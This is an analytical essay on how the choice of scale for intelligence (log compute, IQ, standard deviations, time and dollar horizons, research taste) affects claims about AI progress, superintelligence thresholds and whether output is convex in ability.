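In 2026, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that the logarithm of effective compute is the natural scale for intelligence. The best AI models typically go from solving under 10% of a benchmark to over 90% as effective compute grows by a factor of 3 to 100, averaging about 10. The scores follow symmetrical logistic curves of roughly similar width when plotted against log compute. Against compute itself, the curves are lopsided and far wider for later benchmarks than for earlier ones. The contributor conceded that any scale that preserves the order is formally valid,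 but thought the one with the simplest description was the most informative.

On a benchmark of average width, going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81. If this takes ten times the compute, the odds rise as about the 1.9th power of compute. The chance of success is then symmetric against log compute and steepest at 50%, but against compute itself it is steepest at 24%, so it is convex only below that point.

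In latent-trait models, a person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though some questions take 25 points and others more than 70. If this rise corresponds to the tenfold increase in compute that a benchmark takes, then each tenfold increase is worth 50 IQ points. The contributor treated this as a guess and gave a range of 25 to 100 points. At 50 points each, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, which the contributor thought would start to run into physical limits.

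A reader objected that benchmark design produces these shapes. Nobody releases a benchmark that models already solve, no score can exceed 100%, and designers choose the difficulty so that models won't master the test too quickly. The curves would therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. The contributor replied that the log scale is the simplest description, again because the curves are symmetric and similar in width on it.

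Benchmark designers could also produce the similar widths, which weakens the reply. A designer who wants a benchmark to last about a year will include problems that span about a year of progress, and effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Because that growth has been steady, log compute has risen almost in step with the date. Curves that are symmetrical against log compute are therefore also symmetrical against the date, which nobody proposes as a measure of intelligence. The curves may not be logistic either, since Ho and colleagues found that straight lines with a ceiling predicted benchmark scores about as well.

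The range of 25 to 100 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute is also wide enough to reverse the answer about convexity. For research output with Shockley's spread and a correlation of 0.5 with IQ, 15 more points go with 65% more output. At 50 points per tenfold increase, 15 points correspond to twice the compute, so output would rise as compute to the power 0.72, which is concave. At 25 points, the exponent is 0.36, which is also concave. At 100 points, 15 points correspond to only 1.4 times the compute, and the exponent is 1.45, which is convex.

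### An estimate from neurons

In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (2025), tickybob, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, approached the question through differences between human brains. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation of 10% to 17% of the average. Differences in brain volume, which roughly track neuron counts, account for 5% to 15% of the variance in intelligence test scores. tickybob asked how much neuron counts would have to vary to account for all of that variance.

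If volume explains 5% of the variance, neuron counts would have to vary √(1/0.05), or 4.47, times as much as volume does, which raises the standard deviation from 17% to 76%. The most able of ten billion people should be about 6.5 standard deviations above average, and so would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about 6, times as many "effective" neurons as the median person. For today's language models, the best amount of training compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a model six times as large needs about 36 times the compute, or 1.5 orders of magnitude more.

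Since 6.5 standard deviations are 97.5 IQ points, this is about 65 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute, well within the LessWrong range. But the two estimates imply different gaps in compute between people. In tickybob's model, equal steps in IQ add equal numbers of neurons, so IQ isn't a logarithm of compute. Going from IQ 100 to 115 takes 3.1 times the compute, while the last 15 points before the maximum take only 1.3 times. The model also implies that a person with an IQ of 80 would have no effective neurons.

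In a comment below the post, niplav suggested that the many influences on intelligence might multiply instead of adding up. Effective neuron counts would then be lognormal, and with the same inputs the ablest person would have about 135 times as many as the median person, which corresponds to about 18,000 times the compute. tickybob replied that test results look close to a normal curve, which suggests that the influences add up. Mo Putera noted that test publishers rescale the raw results. The choice between compute ratios of 36 and 18,000 therefore depends on an assumption about spacing that test scores can't settle.

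### What a better algorithm is worth in compute

Researchers can avoid the comparison with IQ by using compute to compare AI models with one another. Epoch AI did this with o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It asked by what factor the training compute of GPT-4o, probably o1's predecessor, would have had to increase for GPT-4o to match o1's scores. This factor is called the compute-equivalent gain.

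Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of a family of ordinary models, plotted against their training compute. It read off the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, then divided this by the compute used to train the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the ratio was about 9, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

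This method anchors ability to an input, compute, instead of an outcome. The spacing of the benchmark scores hardly matters, because the method only finds the compute that gives an equal score. Stretching the top of the scoring scale would stretch the curve and the reasoning model's score together.

The gain depends on the benchmark. For the version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the longest thinking, it was four times as large on a mathematics competition as on the science questions. On about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, so the gain there would be about 1. If a model is worth nine times the compute on one test and no extra compute on another, compute can't measure its ability with a single number.

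Reasoning models also use more compute to answer. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much text, so part of the gain comes from running the model rather than training it. Large gains may also correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text to train on.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises a problem for adding up such gains. A new algorithm might be worth twice the compute in a training run of 10^15 operations and a thousand times the compute in a run of 10^25. If a developer trains one model of each size with the new algorithm, the two models are ten orders of magnitude apart in actual compute but 12.7 apart in the compute the old algorithm would have needed. The gap between models in effective compute therefore depends on which algorithm is chosen as the reference, unless every algorithm's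 advantage is the same at every scale.

### How many researchers is a cleverer researcher worth?

Forecasters of AI progress have also measured ability by the number of ordinary workers who would achieve as much. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what happens after AI takes over all the work of AI research. They count software as having "doubled" when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same hardware. If an improvement makes the AI smarter instead, they convert it into the number of extra copies that would have sped up research by the same amount.

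Davidson estimates that doubling a model's effective training compute is worth about two doublings of the number of copies. The estimate is 1.7 doublings from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. At two doublings, ten times the effective compute is worth a hundred times as many copies, so a model's value, measured in copies, is convex in compute.

A commenter doubted that the conversion makes sense, since a superhuman researcher might make advances in a month that no number of ordinary researchers could. Davidson replied that the model only needs small steps. He supposed, for illustration, that a researcher who is one standard deviation more productive is worth three average researchers, that three times as many researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast, and that each further standard deviation also speeds up progress 1.5 times. On these figures,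 a genius who speeds up progress tenfold is 5.7 standard deviations above average, and the model treats the genius as equivalent to about 500 average researchers. Davidson accepted that 500 average researchers might never match the genius. But the model also assumes, unrealistically, that extra copies keep helping without limit, and he hoped that the two errors would roughly cancel.

Assuming a constant multiplier makes the pace of research exponential in ability. The assumption extends a unit based on the spread of productivity among human researchers to AI systems beyond the ablest human. The discussion also includes an argument for a rising multiplier, which is that an AI cleverer than anyone before it would find many ideas that were nearly out of reach for everyone else. Davidson thought researchers could test this by comparing the best human with the tenth best, and guessed that the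 results would raise his estimate.

Asking how the pace of research varies with compute doesn't require a unit of ability. In the same reply, Davidson calculated that his main assumptions imply a fourfold increase in pace for every tenfold increase in effective training compute. He made a second estimate from a survey of AI researchers, which compared median researchers with the best, and from the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt's guess at how much compute separates weaker from stronger human experts. The result was a 2.2-fold increase, corrected from 1.5 after a reader noticed that he had used the wrong survey figure.

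If a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the pace by 4, the pace rises as compute to the power log₁₀ 4, or 0.60. A multiplier of 2.2 gives an exponent of 0.34. Both curves are concave because their exponents are below 1. For a convex curve, the pace would have to rise more than tenfold. The same model can therefore support both "convex" and "concave", depending on the scale. A hundred times as many copies bring only four times the pace because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work and, in the model, share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that guesswork strongly influences its results, but the estimates would have to be wrong by a wide margin to make the pace convex in compute.

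### Hours

Psychologists tried time as a unit long before AI researchers did. Arthur Jensen studied reaction times partly because milliseconds, unlike IQ points, form a ratio scale. But a unit of time isn't automatically a unit of ability. Suppose three people react in 400, 300 and 200 milliseconds and produce 1, 2 and 3 units of output. Output rises linearly with time saved, but it is concave in speed, which is 2.5, 3.3 and 5 reactions per second. Measuring reaction times doesn't settle whether ability is time saved or speed. Quick reactions are also only loosely associated with high test scores.

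AI researchers use time differently. The nonprofit METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

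If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon was 20 hours long 3.6 months earlier and 10 hours long 3.6 months before that. On an axis marked in hours, the last doubling added as much as all earlier progress combined, so the curve steepens. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling is the same size and the line is straight. Readers may conclude that AI is taking off or that progress is steady, depending on which graph they see.

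If a long task is a chain of one-hour steps and a model fails when it gets any step wrong, then a model with a horizon of 8 hours gets each step right 91.7% of the time, one with a horizon of 16 hours 95.8%, and one with a horizon of 32 hours 97.9%. The gains between these models shrink when measured in reliability per step (4.1 and then 2.1 percentage points) but grow when measured in hours (8 and then 16).

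Time horizons can at least be compared with compute. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, about as fast as effective compute, so the horizon in hours has recently risen roughly linearly with effective compute. METR's earlier estimate of four months per doubling implies eightfold growth a year, which would make the relationship slightly concave. The growth rates of the horizon and of effective compute are both rough, and a small error in either could make the relationship convex or concave.

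Hours are not a good unit of difficulty, because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for a model. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model extensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding, so an hour-long coding task may be much easier for it than an hour-long task that calls for judgement.

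Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this choice of tasks makes extrapolations from METR's chart misleading. He cites OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. This supports the view that a horizon depends on both the model and the set of tasks, though tasks inside a company also change as people give AI harder work.

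### Dollars

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure in money, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent (a model that works on its own) and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. According to METR, the measure has two advantages over the time horizon. The time horizon uses pass-or-fail scores, which discard information about how well a model did, and it doesn't fully specify how much the model may spend on an attempt.

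METR estimated the cost of human progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each contribution. From these two sources, it estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

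METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up a record from March 2026. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The newer models' gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, a concave curve, while the human line was straight. METR could establish both shapes without a scale of ability.

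Even the straight human line depends on how we measure improvement. Contestants needed about the same effort for each 1% cut in training time whether training took 3 minutes or 1.5. But 1% of 3 minutes is 1.8 seconds and 1% of 1.5 minutes is 0.9 seconds, so the returns to human effort diminished when measured in seconds saved.

The horizon is also sensitive to the assumed cost of human work, which METR calls highly uncertain. METR recalculated the horizon for a lower and a higher cost.

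| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR notes that the order of the models is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is ahead at the lowest cost and Opus 4.8 at the other two. Opus 4.8's lead grows from 43% in the middle row to 53% in the last. Because the cost is an hourly wage multiplied by hours of work, a fourfold rise in researchers' pay would move us from the middle row to the last, and both horizons would more than quadruple even though neither model had changed.

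The two curves cross only because an agent's returns diminish faster than a human's. Once agents keep improving as steadily as people do, there may be no budget at which the human catches up, and the horizon would then be undefined. METR suggests that researchers could then describe agents as they describe people, by the cost of each further 1% improvement.

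## Does "somewhat smarter" have a definite size?

We only need to know who ranks higher to call one person smarter than another. Phrases such as "somewhat smarter", "much smarter" and "twice as far ahead" also describe the size of a gap, which can change if we relabel the scores, even when everyone stays in the same order.

Among the four engineers who solve 1, 2, 4 and 8 problems a day, the one with an IQ of 145 is 30 points ahead of the one at 115, who is 15 points ahead of the one at 100. On the second tester's scale the two leads are 6 and 1, and on the third tester's they are 60 and 3. The first lead is therefore 2, 6 or 20 times the second, depending on the scale.

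Rank order shows which of two gaps in ability is larger only when one gap contains the other. On any scale, an engineer at 145 is further ahead of one at 100 than an engineer at 115 is, because 115 lies between 100 and 145. But we can't tell from rank order whether a machine's lead over the best human is larger than the best human's lead over an ordinary one, because neither gap contains the other.

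"Somewhat smarter" usually works in conversation because the speaker and the listener know the same people. A manager who calls one applicant somewhat smarter than another means that the gap is fairly small compared with the usual gaps among applicants, which her colleague has also seen. Neither of them could say what the phrase means for a machine more capable than any person, because nobody has seen the gaps at that level of ability.

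### Machines that design better machines

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers analysed the argument that machines more capable than people would design even more capable machines, and so on until machines far surpassed us. He defined a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The size of this gap depends entirely on the scale. A mouse has roughly 14 million neurons in its cortex and a human roughly 16 billion. If we go by neurons and take "as far beyond" to mean an equal difference, the superintelligence needs about 32 billion, twice the human number. If we take it to mean an equal ratio, it needs about 18 trillion. (Neuron counts are only an illustration here, not a measure of intelligence.)

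The argument relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to an increase of more than 10% in the next generation. Even among humans, he argued, a relatively small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or designs nothing important.

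A 10% increase in intelligence makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, which no intelligence test has. The difference between Turing and an average person is small compared with the difference between a person and a mouse, but large compared with the differences among mathematicians. Chalmers's example is therefore a claim that output is convex in ability, and that claim also depends on the scale.

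Relabelling the scale can remove the explosion. Suppose that, on some scale *x*, each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself. Starting from 1, intelligence reaches 117 after 50 generations, accelerating throughout. If we use ln *x* instead, every generation adds 0.095, so progress is steady. If we use 1 − 1/*x*, intelligence rises from 0 to 0.99 and never reaches 1, so progress levels off. The machines are the same on all three scales, and each generation is smarter than the last.

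Chalmers saw that his argument assumed that intelligence exists and can be measured, so he offered a version without that assumption. It requires a capacity G for which any increase brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that we care about and that a large enough increase in G can always raise a little. This version still needs a scale, because "proportionate" compares amounts of G. It improves on the original if G has a natural unit, such as the amount of progress a laboratory gets from each experiment.

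David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, argued that growth of this kind is unlikely to last. Most of his reasons, such as good ideas becoming harder to find, don't depend on how we measure intelligence. The exception is his argument from evidence that exponentially growing computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and Go.

Players of both games usually measure performance by Elo ratings, and a rise of 400 points multiplies a player's strength, as the odds formula defines it, by ten. If each doubling of compute adds 100 points, it multiplies strength by about 1.8. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in strength. Strength grows slightly more slowly than compute in this example, but it would grow faster if a doubling added more than about 120 points. So a linear trend in ratings is weak evidence against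 Chalmers's thesis, just as an exponential trend in strength would be weak evidence for it. Each side needs a reason to prefer its scale, and predicting the results of games doesn't give them one.

### A superintelligence at twice the gap

Forecasters have tried to be more exact. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicts when AI will take over AI research and how fast AI will improve afterwards. One of its milestones, the superhuman AI researcher, is an AI that matches the best human researcher at the company that builds it. This definition only requires ranking the AI and the researchers by ability, without measuring the gaps between them.

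The definition of the next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, needs a scale with equal units, because it sets the system's lead over the company's best researcher at twice that researcher's lead over the median one. Artificial superintelligence is defined similarly, as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

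In a footnote, the forecasters define the scale by imagining infinitely many people drawn from the process that produced the company's researchers, for example by sampling parallel Earths. They find the AI's percentile among these people and convert it to standard deviations using the normal curve. Test publishers convert raw scores to IQs the same way, except that they use a sample of real people, while the forecasters need an imaginary one for anything above the best human.

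The skill is research taste, the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. The forecasters measure it by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Taste rises exponentially between them, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.5.

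We can use this curve to work out how good a superintelligent researcher would have to be. We calculated the figures below from the model's numbers; the forecasters don't report them. The first row follows their definition, and the other two double the gap on a different scale.

| Scale | Median researcher | Best researcher | Twice the gap beyond the best | Taste at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
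| Standard deviations | 0 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 51 |
| Taste | 1 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Logarithm of rarity | one in 2 | one in 1,000 | one in 250 million | 11 |

An AI that got four times as much from each experiment as the company's best researcher would have a taste of about 15. It would count as superintelligent on the second and third scales but not on the first, where it would need to be almost 14 times as good as the best researcher. On a percentile scale, no AI could qualify, because the best researcher is already at 99.9.

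The forecasters' definition gives "twice the gap" a definite size, which comes from the curve relating taste to standard deviations. If the best researcher's taste is *M* times the median researcher's, the definition requires a taste of *M*³ times the median, because taste is exponential in standard deviations and the threshold is three times as far from the median as the best researcher is. Doubling the gap in taste itself would require only 3*M* − 2 times the median. The full model also has an upper limit on taste, so its figure would be a little lower than *M*³. The forecasters could have avoided standard deviations by setting the threshold directly as a multiple of the best researcher's taste.

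The definition also depends on how many researchers the company has. With 100 researchers instead of 1,000, the best is 2.3 standard deviations above the median and the threshold is 7 above it, which is a taste of about 19 on the same curve. With 10,000, the threshold is 11.2 standard deviations above the median, a taste of about 111. A company that hired more ordinary researchers would therefore have to build a much better AI for it to count as superintelligent.

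The forecasters dealt with a similar problem when they defined artificial superintelligence. Some professions are larger or more selective than others, so the median professional is a different kind of person in each. They therefore define the median as what it would be if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job. This fixes the group, but the choice of group is a convention, like a test publisher's choice of norming sample.

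### Does each standard deviation add the same percentage?

The forecasters have some evidence for the exponential curve. They surveyed 12 people about how much better the top researchers are than others, and compared the gain in taste per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain between the median and the top. If each standard deviation raised taste by the same percentage, as on an exponential curve, the ratio of the two gains would be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher was the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the top researcher was the best of 100.

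This is a sensible test because it compares how much people at different ranks achieve, which has a unit. But the result comes from the opinions of 12 people, and the developers advise great caution about it. The test also covers only the range between the median and the best human. The threshold for a superintelligent researcher lies 6.2 standard deviations above that range, a level that about one researcher in 10²⁰ would reach under a normal distribution. Nobody knows whether such a researcher is possible, or whether one would get 51 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher.

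According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland has since raised his estimate of the ratio between the best and median researcher from 3.7 to 4, in response to a forthcoming evaluation of research taste. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his estimate at 4, and Brendan Halstead put his at 4.35. Under the model's definition, ratios of 3.7, 4 and 4.35 put the threshold for a superintelligent researcher at 51, 64 and 82 times the median taste. If we double the gap in taste instead, the thresholds are 9, 10 and 11. So under the first definition, an 18% difference in the estimated ratio becomes a difference of more than 60% in the threshold.

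Forecasters don't agree on the unit either. Davidson and Houlden converted improvements in ability into extra copies of an AI worker. The AI Futures Project considers copies a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. Both are units of output, so forecasters can at least convert between them within the human range, where we could in principle observe how many median researchers match the best one.

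The project's latest forecasts mostly avoid "twice the gap". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, kept the existing model and its parameter estimates but gave more weight to evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. They focused on the superhuman researcher, which they all now expect in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both milestones are defined by AI matching or beating people, so their meaning doesn't depend on how the ability scale is spaced.

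The forecast date can still depend on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose an AI starts at the median researcher's level and in six months gets halfway to the best researcher, measured in standard deviations. If it keeps improving at that rate in standard deviations, it needs six more months. But its research taste has risen only from 1 to 1.9, about a third of the way to the best researcher's 3.7, so if taste rises at a steady rate, it needs almost another year. A forecaster therefore has to decide which scale progress is steady on, even when the milestone is defined only by rank. One of the simple methods in the update by Lifland and colleagues extends the recent trend in research taste in a straight line and gives July or September 2027.

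### Two scales for the same gain in compute

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you*, a June 2025 post for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt made the choice of scale explicit. He considered what each tenfold increase in effective compute would achieve once AI matches the best humans. He assumed that part of the gain would go into running three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, and gave two models of how much more capable each copy would become.

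In the first, the AI's rank among human professionals improves 20-fold, so the 1,000th best software engineer becomes the 50th best. If the AI already equals the best human, we have to imagine a larger population, and a 20-fold improvement makes it as good as the best person on 20 Earths. In the second, the AI gains about 1.2 standard deviations, assuming ability within a profession follows a normal curve.

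To compare the models, we can follow an AI that starts level with the tenth best person in a field of 2 million, roughly where Greenblatt expected AI to be in AI research when it takes over the work. The ranks in the table are calculated from his assumptions and then converted into standard deviations.

| Tenfold increases in compute | Rank model: SDs above the median | SD model: SDs above the median |
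|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 11.6 |

The first 20-fold improvement in rank adds 0.6 standard deviations, but the sixth adds only 0.4, because the tail of the normal curve thins out faster and faster. After six tenfold increases in compute, Greenblatt's median guess for the first year of fully automated research, the AI is as rare as one person in 13 trillion in the rank model and one in about 6 × 10³⁰ in the SD model. The two models start from the same AI and give fairly similar results after the first tenfold increase, but after six they differ by more than four standard deviations.

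Greenblatt prefers standard deviations for the range above the best humans, mainly because of the game of Go. He guessed that the best Go program anyone could now train would have between a thousand and a hundred million times the effective compute at which programs first beat the best human. He thought it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a player who could match it. At the low end of his compute range, the rank model implies that the program would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths, which is far too weak. At the high end, the figure is about 26 billion Earths, so the example is less clearly evidence against the rank model.

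He also looked at exams that both people and AI models had taken. GPT-4, which he estimated had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the law school admission test and 1.9 higher on an advanced calculus exam. Each standard deviation is that of the people who took that exam, so the figures are based on different groups. He found gains of about one standard deviation between successive OpenAI reasoning models on programming and mathematics contests, and thought these gaps fitted the SD model better than the rank model. But this evidence comes from within the human range, and his preference for the SD model concerns the range above it.

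Near the top of the human range, he expected the rank model to be more accurate, because AI has taken longer to pass the best humans than the SD model predicts. His best guess therefore uses one scale up to about the level of the best humans and another beyond it. He noted that the two models correspond to two assumptions about how fast the share of people ahead of the AI shrinks, and that many others are possible. He also warned that selecting people from ever more Earths can't be taken literally, because the human brain has physical limits.

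### From standard deviations to compute

Neither model shows how much more the abler AI would produce. We can add this by combining Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations with the AI Futures taste curve, which multiplies taste by 3.7 for every 3.1 standard deviations. If *C* is effective compute, measured from any starting point, then ability rises by 1.2 × log₁₀ *C* standard deviations, and taste is multiplied by

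3.7^(1.2 × log₁₀ *C* / 3.1) = *C*^0.22.

Standard deviations have dropped out of the formula, as intelligence did from Altman's, and taste is concave in compute because the exponent is below 1. Ten times the compute multiplies taste by 1.7, and a million times multiplies it by 21. In the rank model, a million times the compute multiplies taste by only about 3.5. The sixfold difference comes entirely from the assumed tail.

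The exponent reaches 1 only if a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 5.5 standard deviations. Greenblatt estimated perhaps 2 to 6 by comparing brain size with IQ, and the training of a Go program suggested 2 to 4, but he put more weight on the smaller gains seen in language models. At 4 standard deviations, the exponent is 0.73, so the relationship is still concave.

Greenblatt's standard deviations are for a whole profession, while the AI Futures Project's are for researchers at a leading AI company. Those researchers probably vary less in skill than a whole profession does, so one standard deviation among them may be a smaller difference in skill. The exponent of 0.22 is therefore rough, but it is close to the one the AI Futures Project used in its median case in December 2025, which was 0.248 doublings of research taste per doubling of effective compute.

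In the AI Futures model, the exponent matters more than the definition of a superintelligence. AI research speeds itself up through better taste alone only if taste grows fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. In the same median case, this would have required 0.315 doublings of taste per doubling of compute. Taste grew more slowly, so each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last, though in 38% of the project's simulations each doubling took less time than the last.

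Later estimates come closer to that line or cross it. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland raised the rate at which AI gains taste, in standard deviations, from 2.1 to 2.3, while Halstead used 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3. Scaling the December exponent by these rates and by the new ratios between best and median researchers, with everything else unchanged, gives about 0.29 for Lifland, 0.36 for Halstead and 0.38 for Kokotajlo. These are not their own results, because their other assumptions differ. All three exponents are well below 1, so taste is concave in compute in each case, but with Halstead's and Kokotajlo's exponents it would grow fast enough to speed up research.

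The update's forecasters point out that effective compute itself can't be defined without some measure of capability, and they doubt that a single amount of training compute still determines how capable a model is.

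## Which statements survive a change of scale?

Rescaling ability changes the gaps between people's scores, but not their order or their output. A statement that depends only on order and output is therefore true on every scale if it is true on one.

### Claims about order and output

Three claims about output stay true under any order-preserving relabelling *T*:

- Output rises with ability. This means that people with higher scores produce more on average than people with lower ones. *T* doesn't change who has the higher score.
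- Output is flat over some range. This means that people at every score between two limits produce the same on average. The same people lie between the new limits. The flat stretch may look longer or shorter on the graph, but it contains the same share of the population.
- Output has a ceiling. This means that nobody produces more than some amount, which is a fact about output alone.

A convex curve never gets less steep, so if output rises with ability and then goes flat, the curve is not convex on any scale of ability. Likewise, a concave curve never gets steeper, so a curve that starts flat and then rises is not concave on any scale.

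A ceiling on output rules out a convex rise only if the ability scale has no upper end. Once a convex curve begins to rise, each equal step adds at least as much as the one before, so on such a scale it would eventually pass any ceiling. A person's chance of solving a problem can't exceed 100%, so it can't rise convexly all the way up a scale with no upper end, though it can on a scale that stops, such as percentiles.

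These claims survive a change of scale because they average output, but comparisons of average scores may not. Suppose everyone in one pay group has an IQ of 115, while half of another group are at 100 and half at 130. Both groups average 115. If we relabel 130 as 145, the second group's average rises to 122.5. The plateau that Keuschnigg and colleagues found in Sweden is an average of scores at each level of pay, so spacing the scores differently could tilt it. Median scores avoid this problem because the person in the middle of a group stays in the middle.

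### Shares and head counts

The share of output that comes from the top 1% of scorers is also the same on every scale, because we need only the order of scores to identify these people and only output to add up what they produce. With the lognormal output of earlier sections (median 1, log standard deviation 1), they produce 9.2% of the total if the test ranks people perfectly. They produce 3.4% if the correlation between IQ and log output is 0.5, 2.1% if it is 0.3, and 1% if the test is unrelated to output. The calculation requires a test that separates the top 1% from everyone else. If 3% of people get the highest possible score, we can't tell which of them belong in the top 1%.

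Comparisons of output between particular people also survive a change of scale. Among the four engineers, the one who solves eight problems a day produces eight times as much as the one who solves one, whatever ability scores we give them. Comparisons between people at stated ranks survive as well. In the lognormal example, a worker at the 99th percentile of output produces about as much as ten median workers. The estimates by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch imply much smaller ratios for ordinary jobs. If output in those jobs is lognormal, a worker at the 99th percentile produces as much as 1.5 median workers in low-complexity jobs, 2.1 in medium-complexity jobs and 2.9 in high-complexity ones.

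An employer who chooses people by test score needs a different figure, because many high scorers have ordinary output. At a correlation of 0.5, people at the 99th percentile of the test produce on average 3.2 times as much as people with the median score. At a correlation of 0.3, they produce twice as much.

Counting how many average people equal one exceptional person makes sense only if output adds up across people, as parcels delivered or problems solved do. Davidson accepted that 500 average researchers might never match a genius, and in that case no number of them equals the genius, whatever scale is used for ability.

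### More convex than pay

We can't say on every scale that output is convex in ability, but we can say that one kind of output is more convex than another. Suppose that each standard deviation of IQ doubles a person's expected number of patents and multiplies expected pay by 1.3. At *z* standard deviations above the mean, patents are 2^*z* and pay is 1.3^*z*, both as multiples of their levels at IQ 100. The pay equation gives *z* = ln(pay) / ln 1.3, so

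patents = 2^(ln(pay) / ln 1.3) = pay^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) = pay^2.64.

People whose score goes with 10% more pay have about 29% more patents, whether we label the scores as IQs, percentiles or anything else. The table shows the pay and patent curves on three scales.

| Ability score | Patents | Pay | Patents in terms of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 2^*z* (convex) | 1.3^*z* (convex) | pay^2.64 |
| *u* = 2^*z* | *u* (straight) | *u*^0.38 (concave) | pay^2.64 |
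| *v* = 4^*z* | *v*^0.5 (concave) | *v*^0.19 (concave) | pay^2.64 |

Mathematicians call this relation relative convexity. Katz, Samorodnitsky and Kochman (2023), in *Optimal Discrimination Between Two Pure States and Dolinar-Type Coherent-State Detection*, define a curve *f* as convex relative to a curve *g* if *f* = φ(*g*) for some convex function φ that never falls. In the patent example, φ raises pay to the power 2.64. Katz et al. date the idea to the 1930s, and Palmer (2003), in *Relative Convexity*, credits it to B. Jessen.

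Economists use the same idea to compare people's attitudes to risk (Pratt 1964, *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*). One person is more averse to risk than another if her utility curve for money is a concave transformation of the other's. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, points out that an increasing transformation always links two increasing functions of one variable, so the comparison depends only on which way that transformation bends.

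For smooth rising curves, Katz and colleagues give a test that explains why the ability scale doesn't matter. The curve *f* is convex relative to *g* if *f*″/*f*′ is at least as large as *g*″/*g*′ everywhere. With *z* as the score, this ratio is ln 2, or 0.69, for patents and ln 1.3, or 0.26, for pay. If we relabel each score *x* as *T*(*x*), the ratio for *f* becomes

(*f*″/*f*′ − *T*″/*T*′) / *T*′.

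The relabelling subtracts the same amount from both curves' ratios and divides both by the same positive number, so the larger ratio stays larger. But the subtraction can change a ratio's sign, which determines whether that curve is convex or concave.

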